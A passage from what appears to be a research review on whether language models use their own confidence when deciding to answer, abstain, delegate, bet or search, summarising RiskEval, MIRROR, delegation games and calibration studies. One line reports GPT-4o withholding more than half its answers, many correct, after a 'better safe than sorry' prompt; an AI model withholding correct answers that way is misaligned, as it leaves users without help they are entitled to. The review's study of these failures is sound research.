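How much a model relies on its uncertainty may depend on training. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that even before instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence matched the uncertainty in its direct answers better than chance. The match improved with instruction tuning and further training. Training the model only to choose between answering and delegating also carried over to its stated confidence, as we would expect if both tasks draw on one internal signal. Interventions on the relevant directions changed the stated confidence but largely preserved answer accuracy, so they did not work simply by making the model worse at the task.

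### The largest influence can still be too small

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence drives decisions, while results from the delegation games suggest that models make limited use of it. They disagree mostly because Kumaran and colleagues compare confidence with other predictors of a model's decisions, whereas the delegation games compare those decisions with the ones the model could make if it used its confidence fully.

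The improvement in fit from adding GPT-4o's confidence in phase 2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between confidence and abstention. The best model in Ackerman's study reached a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 between entropy and delegation. The comparison is loose because the tasks and controls differ, but it does not suggest that confidence influenced decisions much more strongly in one study than in the other.

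Confidence is the strongest measured predictor in the regression, but most of the variation in the tendency to abstain comes from something else. A logistic regression treats this tendency as a weighted sum of the predictors plus an unexplained remainder, which has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29. Confidence has a standardized weight of 0.99, so it contributes a variance of 0.98. If we ignore the other predictors, that is 23% of the total variance.

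Some of this remainder may be confidence that phase 1 did not capture. Gemma's phase 1 activations, recorded just before it answered, predicted its phase 2 abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the team removed what the two confidence measures could explain. Controlling for difficulty, retrieval and wording lowered this only to 0.75. The team regards this extra signal as part of a richer internal sense of confidence. But a correctness probe on the same activations did not improve the prediction of abstention beyond the two confidence measures, so the extra signal may have little to do with whether the answer is right. The signal was also much weaker at the end of the question, before Gemma had read the options, so it could partly reflect how the options look.

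Of the four failures described earlier, these experiments make an unread signal the least likely, at least for GPT-4o. Other influences besides the signal affect whether the model answers, and its threshold changes with the prompt. In the delegation games, GPT-4o tended to answer when it should have delegated. When a prompt told it "It's better to be safe than sorry", it withheld more than half its answers, including many that were right.

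## Choices that ignore the cost of being wrong

A prompt can state exactly how confident a model should be before it answers. If the prompt gives only payoffs, the model has to work out that threshold itself and adjust it when the payoffs change. Researchers can test whether it does this by keeping the questions the same and varying the penalty for an error or a request for help.

### Raising the penalty for errors

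Wang and colleagues ran such a test, called RiskEval, on ten models released in 2025. They gave each model the scoring rule described earlier, in which a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining scores zero, then asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest part of GPQA, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

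Abstention hardly changed with the penalty on any of the three tests. Stated confidence didn't change much either, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was too low. The results were almost the same. But both prompts asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged it to give one.

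The table shows results for eight of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ. For the last column, Wang and colleagues applied the threshold outside the model, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence in it was high enough.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | Score from the model's own decisions | Score from the confidence-based rule |
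|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.73 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 0.84 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 0.74 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 76% | 0.47 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | 0.82 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

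On this scale the penalty for a wrong answer is slightly less than 1, so GPT-4.1-mini's score of −0.853 means it answered more than 85% of the questions wrongly when it could have abstained. The confidence-based rule raised all ten models' scores by 0.31 to 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often had useful confidence signals and didn't use them.

### Why abstaining on everything does better

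A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which is higher than any of the ten models scored under the confidence-based rule. GPT-5-nano came closest, and its stated confidence was so low that the rule discarded most of its answers. When most answers are wrong and each error carries a large penalty, any policy that answers less often will gain a lot, so a large gain from the rule doesn't show that a model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

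A better comparison is with discarding the same number of answers at random. If a model answers every question, the share of answers that the rule keeps equals the share of the model's decisions that agree with the rule, which Wang and colleagues report as 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Keeping a random 62% of its answers would score about 0.62 × −0.775, or −0.48, and the rule scored −0.46. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the same calculation gives −0.14 for random choice, compared with −0.12 for the rule. These estimates are rough because the models occasionally abstained, but they suggest that nearly all the gain came from answering fewer questions.

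The rule didn't do better because the models were poorly calibrated. At these penalties, it kept only answers with a stated confidence of at least 91%. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored −0.462 under the rule, so on average it must have given a wrong answer with at least 91% confidence on more than 46% of the questions. The ten models' calibration errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so a threshold that is optimal for a calibrated model is not optimal for them.

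Some of the models did have informative confidence, by a different measure. Wang and colleagues discarded each model's answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers at each step. If confidence were uninformative, this average would match the model's overall accuracy, which we can estimate as average confidence minus calibration error. The average was 53% for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with an estimated overall accuracy of about 39%. The figures were 43% and 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. GPT-4.1-mini showed no such advantage, at 5% and 7%.

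On GPQA the models were better calibrated, and the rule had a better chance of scoring higher than always abstaining. At penalties of 10 or more, it scored above 0 for three of the ten models, but never higher than 0.007. Gains should be small here because a correct answer earns at most 1/11, or about 0.09, on this scale.

On GSM8K, using stated confidence could lower a model's score. GPT-5-nano got about 97% of the problems right, but its stated confidence averaged only 81%. At the high penalties, the rule discarded so many correct answers that the model's score fell from 0.005 to 0.002.

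RiskEval is therefore stronger evidence about how models respond to payoffs than about how they use their confidence. A model doesn't need to judge individual questions to see that it should leave a very hard exam blank when each wrong answer loses 100 points, yet the models didn't adopt even this crude policy.

### Models that respond, but not enough

Some larger models do abstain more when errors are penalized more heavily. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a threshold, and said how much credit an abstention would earn. The thresholds were 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. With one exception,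 the models abstained more each time the threshold rose.

The scores at a penalty of 1 point show that these abstentions were partly well chosen. Always abstaining would score 0, and always answering would score 2a − 1, where a is the model's accuracy in the condition that told it never to abstain.

| Model | Accuracy when told never to abstain | Score if it always answered | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
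| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | −0.08 | 0.14 |

All four models beat both fixed policies, which the confidence-based rule did not do on Humanity's Last Exam. So they must have had some indication of which answers were likely to be wrong, though it could have been a surface cue such as how obscure a question looked. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, however, all four scored below 0 and would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but a threshold for answering that rose too little with the penalty would have the same effect.

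An earlier test, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), had similar results with multiple-choice questions. Its four payoff settings ranged from 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one to 8 points and −1. If refusing earns 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 89% in the first of these settings and 11% in the second. According to Moon's summary, leading models refused more as the penalty grew but didn't maximize their expected score. They made better choices when the test presented the decision separately from the question.

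Moon found no such response in his own experiments on small open models. He tested 12 versions of four models with the same wording as Kalai and colleagues. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by an average of 5.5 percentage points. When he added a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the models abstained on more than 90% of questions, but raising the threshold had almost no effect (a fall of 0.8 points).

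Moon also looked for decisions that contradict each other. A model that is too unsure to answer at a 50% threshold can't be sure enough to answer at 90%, unless the threshold changes its belief. Without the added line, one version abstained at some threshold and answered at a higher one on 40% of the questions. The average across the 12 versions was 13.5%.

Model size may explain some of the difference between these studies, but not all. GPT-5-mini's abstentions hardly changed in RiskEval. But when Kalai and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA, it left 63% of questions unanswered with no scoring rule and only 1.5% when told never to abstain. So it can change how often it abstains when the prompt tells it what to do, whereas RiskEval stated the penalty and left the model to work out the confidence threshold for answering.

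### Paying for help that can only lose points

Whether a model should abstain under a penalty depends on how likely it is to be right, so researchers need to estimate that probability before calling its decision a mistake. You and colleagues avoided this problem by including conditions in which one choice was worse whatever the model knew. Seven small open-weight models either answered a question or consulted an expert, under 54 combinations of the expert's stated accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed fee (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) and a waiting penalty (six values from 0 to 1.5 points). As in the delegation rule, a model should answer if its probability of being right exceeds the expert's accuracy minus the fee and the waiting penalty. At the highest waiting penalty this threshold is always negative, so answering is always the better choice. As the section on delegation games reported, all seven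 models still asked for help in this condition, on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials.

The models often asked for help more when the penalty for waiting was higher. When the penalty rose from 0 to 0.1 points, requests for help should have fallen by 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, but in four of the seven models they rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. Six of the seven asked more often at the highest penalty than with no penalty.

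Yet across the 54 conditions, the models asked for help more often when they were less confident. Doubling the odds of being right reduced the odds of asking by about 30% in the model where this link was weakest and by about 61% where it was strongest. In five models, a higher penalty for waiting also increased requests at every level of confidence. With a penalty of 0.1 points, Qwen3-32B asked for help on 84% of the tenth of questions it was most confident about. Under the rule, no model would have asked on more than 5% of such questions.

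Part of the effect seems to come from mentioning a wait. When asking cost nothing, five of the seven models asked more often, by up to 23 percentage points, when told that the expert would reply after 0 seconds. You et al. also copied activations between two versions of a prompt for the same question. In 18 of 36 comparisons, copying in either direction shifted the decision as expected. This is some evidence that the wording and the cost affect the decision through identifiable internal states.

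### Larger models and simple arithmetic

A wider test by You and colleagues, covering 46 models from nine developers, gives a better idea of how common such requests are. At the highest waiting cost, 28 models clearly asked more than 5% of the time, including the 16 mentioned earlier that asked more than half the time. Persistent asking is common, but the other 18 models either avoided the guaranteed loss or asked too rarely to be clearly above 5%.

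The 46 included two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers plotted these models' results as curves but didn't report their rates or whether they are among the 28, so we can't infer how GPT-6 models behave from the overall counts. They also tested the two models with an expert who was right 95% of the time instead of 80%. They used 100 questions at one accuracy and a different 1,000 at the other, so a difference between the two curves could come from the questions as well as from the expert's accuracy.

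The seven main models chose badly partly because they had trouble combining the numbers. In the tests without questions, described earlier, supplying both expected scores raised the share of correct choices from 58.5–69.0% to 83.4–99.7%. Reasoning was turned off, so without these scores the models had to subtract the cost and compare the results without writing anything down. Models that can work through the calculation might do better, although the reasoning models in RiskEval responded little to the penalty.

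Giving models the expected scores didn't solve the problem when they also had to answer a question. You et al. gave three of the models science questions along with a table showing their confidence and the expected score from asking. Under the original scoring terms, the table lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by between 6 and 36 percentage points. At best it raised the expected score by 0.026 points per question, a difference that could be due to chance, and at worst it lowered it by 0.265.

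### What training changed

You and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models to make better decisions. Their method, confidence-anchored payoff training, rewards a model for choosing the action with the higher expected score, calculated from the model's confidence before training. They compared this with two other training objectives. On new questions with similar payoffs, all three objectives reduced regret in all three models, by 59% to 87%. The average loss fell from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041.

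A control experiment suggests that much of this gain didn't require learning how payoffs work. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on prompts whose accuracies and costs didn't match the decisions it was learning to make, so it could not learn from them which costs make asking worthwhile. Its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% under the main method. In a separate check, the researchers varied the value of asking above and below the model's confidence, and its decisions almost never switched. It had apparently learned a fixed habit that suited most of the training conditions. When the cost applied to answering instead of asking, this training increased its regret by 0.096 points.

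Training also made the models less consistent. Consulting an expert who is right 80% of the time with no deduction is worth the same as consulting one who is right 95% of the time with a 0.15-point deduction, so a model should make the same choice in both cases. You et al. gave models sets of three equivalent offers and checked whether they treated all three alike. The models failed to do so in 5% to 10% of the sets before training and in 11% to 31% afterward.

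A model's regret can fall even as its choices become less consistent. A model that always answers is perfectly consistent because it ignores the offer. Once a model responds to accuracy and cost, it can give one of them too much weight and treat equivalent offers differently. The offers in this test were also worth only about 0.1 points more or less than the model's own answer, so a small misjudgment could change the decision. The trained models had learned to respond to the payoffs but had not fully learned to combine them into a single expected score.

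### Routing by average accuracy

In You and colleagues' trivia task, described earlier, an external rule chose between the answers of eight small models and those of Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64% of the time. The rule scored 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models' own decisions when it used their calibrated confidence, and 0.185 to 0.276 points more when it used only their average accuracy. The average-accuracy version made the same choice for every question in a given condition, so its gain could not have come from confidence in individual answers.

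Gemma-4-E4B-it is the clearest case. Its calibrated confidence was 51.6% on every question, so it gave no information about which answers were right. The external rule still raised its score by 0.271 points per question, the second-largest improvement of the eight. The rule helped because the model's own choices had lost points by not suiting the scoring. Gemma had asked for help on 90% of questions even when doing so took at least half a point off its score.

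The task's design limited how much confidence could help. The researchers used 18 conditions, with six cost levels each described in three ways. Two descriptions put the cost on consulting, and one put it on answering. When consulting costs 0.8 or 1.5 points, the model should always answer, because consulting would earn less than zero even at the lower cost (0.64 − 0.8). When answering costs 0.45 points or more, the model should always consult, because even a certain answer would earn at most 0.55 points. The best choice therefore doesn't depend on confidence in 7 of the 18 conditions. In the other 11, a good confidence signal could have improved on the average, but the models' stated confidence was too weak to do so.

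RiskEval needed the same comparison with a rule based on average accuracy. The rule would answer every question if the model's average accuracy exceeded the threshold, and none otherwise. On Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, it would answer none and score 0. Deciding by confidence in individual answers would have to score above 0 to show that this confidence helps.

### Which failures these are

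RiskEval shows that the models didn't set their threshold for answering according to the payoffs, but it can't fully distinguish a model that uses the wrong threshold from one that ignores its confidence. A model that answers whenever its confidence exceeds 5% and a model that answers by default would both rarely abstain. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know whether the few abstentions came on the questions with the lowest confidence. Models such as GPT-4.1-mini also lacked a useful confidence signal on Humanity's Last Exam.

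The study by You and colleagues provides better evidence against the idea that models ignore their own confidence, because its models asked the expert more often when they were less confident. The main failure was that they used the wrong threshold for asking. The threshold hardly responded to the expert's accuracy and often moved the wrong way when the penalty for asking increased. Mentioning a wait that carried no penalty also affected the models' choices, which suggests that wording outweighed confidence too. In the trivia task, the models' confidence contained little useful information, so correcting the threshold recovered about as many points as that confidence could provide.

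## How the use of confidence changes with the task and the prompt

Small changes of wording can alter how a model uses its confidence. A stated threshold had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B until Kumaran and colleagues paraphrased the instruction. Most of the models that You and colleagues tested asked for free help more often when the prompt mentioned a wait of zero seconds. A result from one task may not hold for another, and the remedy depends on how the tasks differ.

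### Signal, link and threshold

In 1996, Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith proposed that people compare their confidence with a threshold before they report a memory. In an example from *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism*, a witness says that a hat was "navy blue" if confident enough, and otherwise tries a vaguer answer such as "dark". A new context could change how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (the signal), how much the decision depends on confidence (the link), or how much confidence is needed to answer (the threshold).

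In people, the ability to judge one's own learning and the ability to act on that judgment can fail separately. *Memory monitoring and memory control in chronic stroke patients* describes two patients who divided their study time according to how well they thought they had learned each word pair, although those judgments were inaccurate. Two other patients judged their learning accurately but did not use those judgments to divide their study time.

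Suppose a model knows the answers to questions 1 and 2 but not to questions 3 and 4, and answers when its confidence exceeds 0.5. The table shows what it might do under a new prompt.

| What the new prompt changes | Confidence on the four questions | Rule for answering | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | Confidence above 0.5 | 1 and 2 |
| Signal | 0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 | Confidence above 0.5 | 1 and 3 |
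| Link | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | Answer short questions (1 and 3) | 1 and 3 |
| Threshold | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | Confidence above 0.3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

A changed signal and a changed link lead to the same decisions here, so a researcher has to measure confidence again under the new prompt to tell them apart. The AUROC for correctness falls from 1 to 0.75 if the signal changes, but stays at 1 if only the link does. To separate the link from the threshold, the researcher can fit an equation to the decisions in each context:

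log-odds of answering = b × (C − τ)

C is the confidence measured in that context, b is the strength of the link, and τ is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or not. If b is near 0, τ means little. As in Kumaran and colleagues' equation, errors in measuring C can make the link look weak. Such errors are likely when C is measured in another context, since the models Ackerman tested changed nearly 30% of their answers between the baseline test and the game.

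### Bets that contradict earlier forecasts

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) measured models' confidence in one conversation and observed a related decision in another. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small). The decisions were bets on forecasting questions, calls to a search tool, and responses to a user who challenged an answer.

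For the bets, each model had $100 and saw a market price m, the market's probability of "Yes". A model that believes the probability is p should bet on Yes if p is above m and on No if p is below m. To maximize expected money, it should stake everything. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, it should follow the Kelly criterion and stake a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money on Yes, or (m − p)/m on No.

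The team first tested whether the models could bet correctly on a fair coin when the market price for heads was 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best possible bet every time. All the others except Gemma always chose the right side, though some staked the wrong amount under logarithmic utility. The prompt may have contributed to those errors, because its worked example gave a bet of $13.30 on No for a belief of 15% and a price of 25%, while the Kelly criterion gives $40.

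The main test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. The models first forecast each event without seeing a price. Some forecasts were token probabilities for "T" (it will happen) against "F", and others were stated probabilities. In a new conversation, the models saw the price and placed a bet. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet for their own forecast than a bet of zero would have been.

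The bets matched the side implied by the forecasts at most 79% of the time, whatever the model, utility function or measure of confidence. The GPT models mostly bet on the wrong side. The side a model chose under one utility function correlated at about 90% with the side it chose under the other, so these bets were not random.

Pal and colleagues do not make it entirely clear what counted as the wrong side. In the coin toss, they defined the right side by the best bet, but they describe the forecasting errors as bets against the side a model believes in. The two can differ, since a model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it when the price is 75%.

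### Whether the price explains the mismatch

The models saw the market price only when they bet, and that price is evidence. Each Metaculus question had at least 100 forecasters, so a sensible bettor might revise its forecast toward theirs. Suppose it takes a weighted average of its own forecast and the price, giving its own forecast a weight w. Its new belief is

p′ = wp + (1 − w)m, so p′ − m = w(p − m)

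If w is above 0, p′ is on the same side of the price as p, so the bettor should stake less but not change sides. If it adopts the price completely, it has no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt still required a bet, so its bets would match its first forecast about half the time. Learning from the price can therefore explain small bets and a match rate that falls toward 50%, but not a majority of bets on the wrong side.

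Reasoning is a more plausible source of reversals. In the betting task, models were told that the market was inefficient and that they should form their own estimate, and they could reason before answering. Their "T" or "F" forecast was a single character. A model might have changed its forecast after thinking, in which case the reversal would not show a weak link between forecast and bet. The stated probabilities are a fairer comparison because the models gave them after an analysis, but they too matched the bets at most 79% of the time.

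A direct test would compare each bet with an estimate made after the model had seen the price. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) uses this kind of design for games with hidden information, comparing a model's action with the belief it states at the moment it acts. The two sometimes disagreed there too, so the delay between measuring belief and observing action can't explain every mismatch.

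### Searching and defending an answer

The second test used 400 trivia questions. After measuring each model's confidence, Pal and colleagues asked each question again and offered a search tool. They told the model that the tool gave reliably correct answers but to use it only if unsure. Since "unsure" doesn't specify a threshold, they tested only whether searches became rarer as confidence rose. They sorted the questions into ten equal groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching. Most correlations were moderately positive, but those for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities were close to 0.

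In the third test, a user replied "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", whether or not that was true. A model that uses its confidence should keep its answer more often when its confidence is higher. The table shows the same kind of rank correlation, here between token-probability confidence and how often a model kept its answer.

| Model | Predicting code output | SimpleQA | GPQA | Grade-school math |
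|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | −0.89 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Small | 0.35 | 0.81 | −0.47 | 1.00 |

The GPT models behaved consistently here, although they had done badly at betting. The other models' results depended heavily on the questions. Some of that variation is noise, because each correlation comes from only ten groups. A model whose decisions had nothing to do with its confidence would still score beyond ±0.65 about once in twenty tests. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A model that kept 90% of its least confident answers and 91% of its most confident ones would score 1 if the rate rose steadily in between.

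Llama's score of −0.89 on SimpleQA is too extreme to dismiss as noise, but it depends on how confidence is measured. When the team measured confidence by sampling 100 answers and counting how many agreed with the original, the same decisions to keep or change an answer scored +0.64. Mistral's score on GPQA rose from −0.47 to +0.76 with the same change of measure. Because only the measure changed, the negative score doesn't show that Llama used confidence backwards.

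The team also tried three additions to the prompt with the open models. An instruction to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about the rest raised the average correlation by 0.06 for token probabilities and 0.12 for sampling. Asking for a percentage confidence after the answer raised these correlations by 0.01 and 0.19. An instruction to answer briefly, which didn't mention confidence, raised them by 0.02 and 0.10. On GPQA, each of the three additions raised Gemma's sampling-based score from 0.12 to above 0.9, so the improvement there could not have depended on telling Gemma to act on its confidence.

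Across all three tests, better-calibrated models were only slightly more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 and ranged from −0.46 to 0.69 across the tests. The correlation between accuracy and consistency averaged 0.51. No test included more than seven models, so even a correlation of 0.75 in one of them could be due to chance.

Calibration may also be the wrong property to examine, since a perfectly calibrated model such as Model A in the first section may have no differences in confidence to act on. Discrimination would be a better property to examine. These results do show that a model can have a low calibration error and still not act on its confidence.

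### Five measures of caution

Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, compared several kinds of decision on the same questions (this is not the Wang behind RiskEval). The benchmark has 5,000 questions in eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social understanding. It has five ways of detecting caution:

- The model answers and bets 1 to 10 points, which it wins if right and loses if wrong.
- It answers for 3 points if right and −1 if wrong, or skips the question for 1 point.
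- It chooses between a harder question with larger payoffs and an easier one.
- It can use a tool, consult an expert or ask for a review.
- It answers freely, and a program counts hedges and caveats.

The first two formats should lead to the same decisions. A bet of w points has an expected value of w(2c − 1), so the best bet is 10 points when confidence c is above 0.5 and 1 point when it is below. The threshold for skipping is (1 + 1)/(3 + 1), which is also 0.5. A confidence-based policy would therefore bet 10 points on exactly the questions it would answer rather than skip. The other three formats have different thresholds or none at all, so one shouldn't expect all five to agree perfectly.

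Even so, agreement was very low. For the eight models with enough data, the average rank correlation between pairs of measures ranged from −0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.36 for DeepSeek R1, with a mean of 0.09. So the questions a model seems unsure about depend heavily on the format. These correlations don't show whether the signal, the link or the threshold differs.

The format can also change the answers themselves. In a check on three models, average accuracy was 57% when they answered freely, 61% when they also rated their confidence, and 71% when they bet on their answers. Part of this difference may arise because the three figures do not cover exactly the same questions.

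### Forced deferral in MIRROR

MIRROR's main result comes from tasks with two parts, each from a different domain. Wang classed a domain as weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The confident failure rate is the share of parts in weak domains that a model attempted by itself and got wrong. Wang tested 16 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, under four conditions. The table also gives accuracy on attempted parts, calculated from results for 11 of the models across all domains.

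| Condition | Confident failure rate | Parts attempted | Accuracy on attempted parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 89.8% | 36% |
| Model sees its own scores | 0.605 | 84.7% | 37% |
| Scores and an instruction to use them | 0.514 | 76.5% | 38% |
| External program routes weak domains to help | 0.143 | 45.7% | 46% |

Wang concludes that models have some self-knowledge but need an external system to act on it. However, a part that a model defers can't count as a failure, so forcing the model to defer in weak domains lowers the failure rate almost by definition. A model that deferred every part would score 0. The same problem affects a comparison with routing by confidence. When both methods deferred the same number of parts, the failure rate was 0% with routing by domain and about 32% with a confidence threshold, because routing by domain had removed exactly the parts that the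 measure counts.

Accuracy on attempted parts is more informative. It rose by 10 percentage points under external routing, so the domain scores helped select which parts to attempt. But most of the benefit came from getting more help. If the helper is always right, overall success rises from 42.6% to 75.3%, while handing the same number of parts to the helper at random would give about 70.8% (0.457 × 36.1% + 54.3%). With a helper who is right half the time, Wang estimates a rise from 37.3% to 47.5%, and random selection would reach about 43.6%.

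Showing the models their scores made them attempt slightly fewer parts, and the instruction reduced the number further, but accuracy on attempted parts hardly changed. The models seem to have slightly raised their threshold for attempting a part without getting better at selecting the parts they could answer correctly. The test provides little evidence about item-level confidence, though, because the scores were averages for whole domains.

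MIRROR's measure of self-knowledge is weak. It is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when betting and its accuracy when answering freely, so it can't be negative and doesn't show whether the model bet more on its right answers. The paper's failure figures also don't fully agree. The text gives a range of 0.387 to 0.937 for the failure rate without information, but the main table lists DeepSeek-V3 at 1.000. That would mean DeepSeek-V3 attempted every part in its weak domains and got them all wrong, although it answered 39% of the ordinary questions correctly.

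In Wang's checks, external routing lowered the failure rate by 53% to 61% under three definitions of a weak domain, less than the headline 76%. These reductions still depend on how the measure treats deferrals.

### When actions change more than forecasts

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested how adding information to the prompt affected models' forecasts and their decisions about whether to forecast. It asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whether an asset's price would rise over the next ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They gave a forecast in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators. Yet the average distance between their stated probabilities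 and 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

The panel thus changed how often the models gave forecasts much more than how confident they said they were, which fits a lower confidence threshold for forecasting or a weaker link between confidence and the decision to forecast. But a model can give a forecast without claiming to know the outcome. With the full panel, the models gave a probability at least 15 points from 50% in only 7.5% of cases. Most of the additional forecasts were close to even odds, and the prompt set no penalty for forecasting.

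An instruction to judge first whether the question was knowable reduced the models' rate of forecasts from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. After the first instruction, the models called the outcome irreducibly uncertain in 90% of full-panel cases, and they almost never then gave a forecast. They could evidently make this judgment when asked, but the result doesn't show that they had already made it without the instruction. Writing that an outcome was unpredictable may itself have led them to decline to forecast.

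The effect also varied between models. In a second experiment, three Claude models accounted for most of it, while four models never gave a forecast and three nearly always did. The same model could also behave very differently on different questions. With a full panel of market data, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a forecast in 45.8% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 12.5%. On questions about cryptocurrency, sports and weather, with shorter panels, Haiku never gave a forecast and Opus gave one in 86.1% of cases.

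### Subjects, tasks and the source of an answer

A model's confidence can be more informative on some subjects than on others, even when no decision is involved. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 5,000 trivia questions. He measured how much a model's token-probability confidence reduced the uncertainty about whether its answer was right, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). All four models scored lowest on science and technology. Gemma 2, for example, scored 0.08 there and 0.28 on popular culture.

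A confidence threshold that works well for one subject may therefore screen out few errors in another. Accuracy can also change without the signal changing. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1 made all four models less accurate, but the score varied by less than 0.03 in three of them.

The subject of the task also seemed to matter in the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, where models decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was 8 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones on a learning task, and 93 points higher on a task about comparing quantities. But Sonnet got 97.7% of the 88 quantity questions right, so the second figure depends on two wrong answers. The same difference for GLM-5 was 0 on one task and 59 points on another, where it made only five errors. Cacioli found that 12 of the 20 models had different patterns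 on different tasks, but he ran each item only once, so some of this variation is probably noise.

Six learning questions designed to mislead provide stronger evidence. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. Several of these models selectively withdrew wrong answers on other tasks, so their confidence signal probably failed on these questions.

The battery also compares withdrawing an answer with seeking help beforehand. In one task, answering directly earned full credit if right, taking a hint earned half credit, and declining earned a quarter. Across models, the gap in withdrawal rates correlated at only 0.17 with how often they answered directly. Cacioli interprets this to mean that monitoring after an answer may be separate from regulation before it. His example is Sonnet, which withdrew errors selectively but answered 98.6% of the questions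 in this task directly.

Sonnet may have needed few hints, since it earned 91% of the available credit. The correlation also compares how selectively a model withdraws with how often it answers directly, and the rate of direct answers depends largely on the threshold and on how many answers the model knows. A fair comparison would test whether a model sought help on the questions it would have got wrong.

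Cacioli also reports that more accurate models tended to be worse at withdrawing errors, but the correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal gap across the battery's models was slightly positive (0.16). He cited a result from his trivia study as independent support, then withdrew it in July 2026 because his scoring program had missed correct answers inside longer sentences. A human check found that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers. After he corrected the program, accuracy no longer predicted how informative a model's confidence was.

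A model's calibration may depend more on how it arrives at an answer than on its overall accuracy. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compares models that are less able for different reasons, such as damaged memory, shortened reasoning or smaller size, as well as models that answer from supplied evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration. Partial or outdated memory produced much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or reasoning from evidence. A model might therefore abstain sensibly on a subject it knows nothing about, yet answer too often on one it half remembers, even if it applies the same confidence threshold to both.

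## Cues that stand in for confidence

People can also feel sure of an answer they never learned because the question looks familiar. Psychologists who study this error argue that people infer from cues how well they know something, rather than observing it directly. The same idea helps explain what a model's rule of thumb might consist of.

### How people judge what they know

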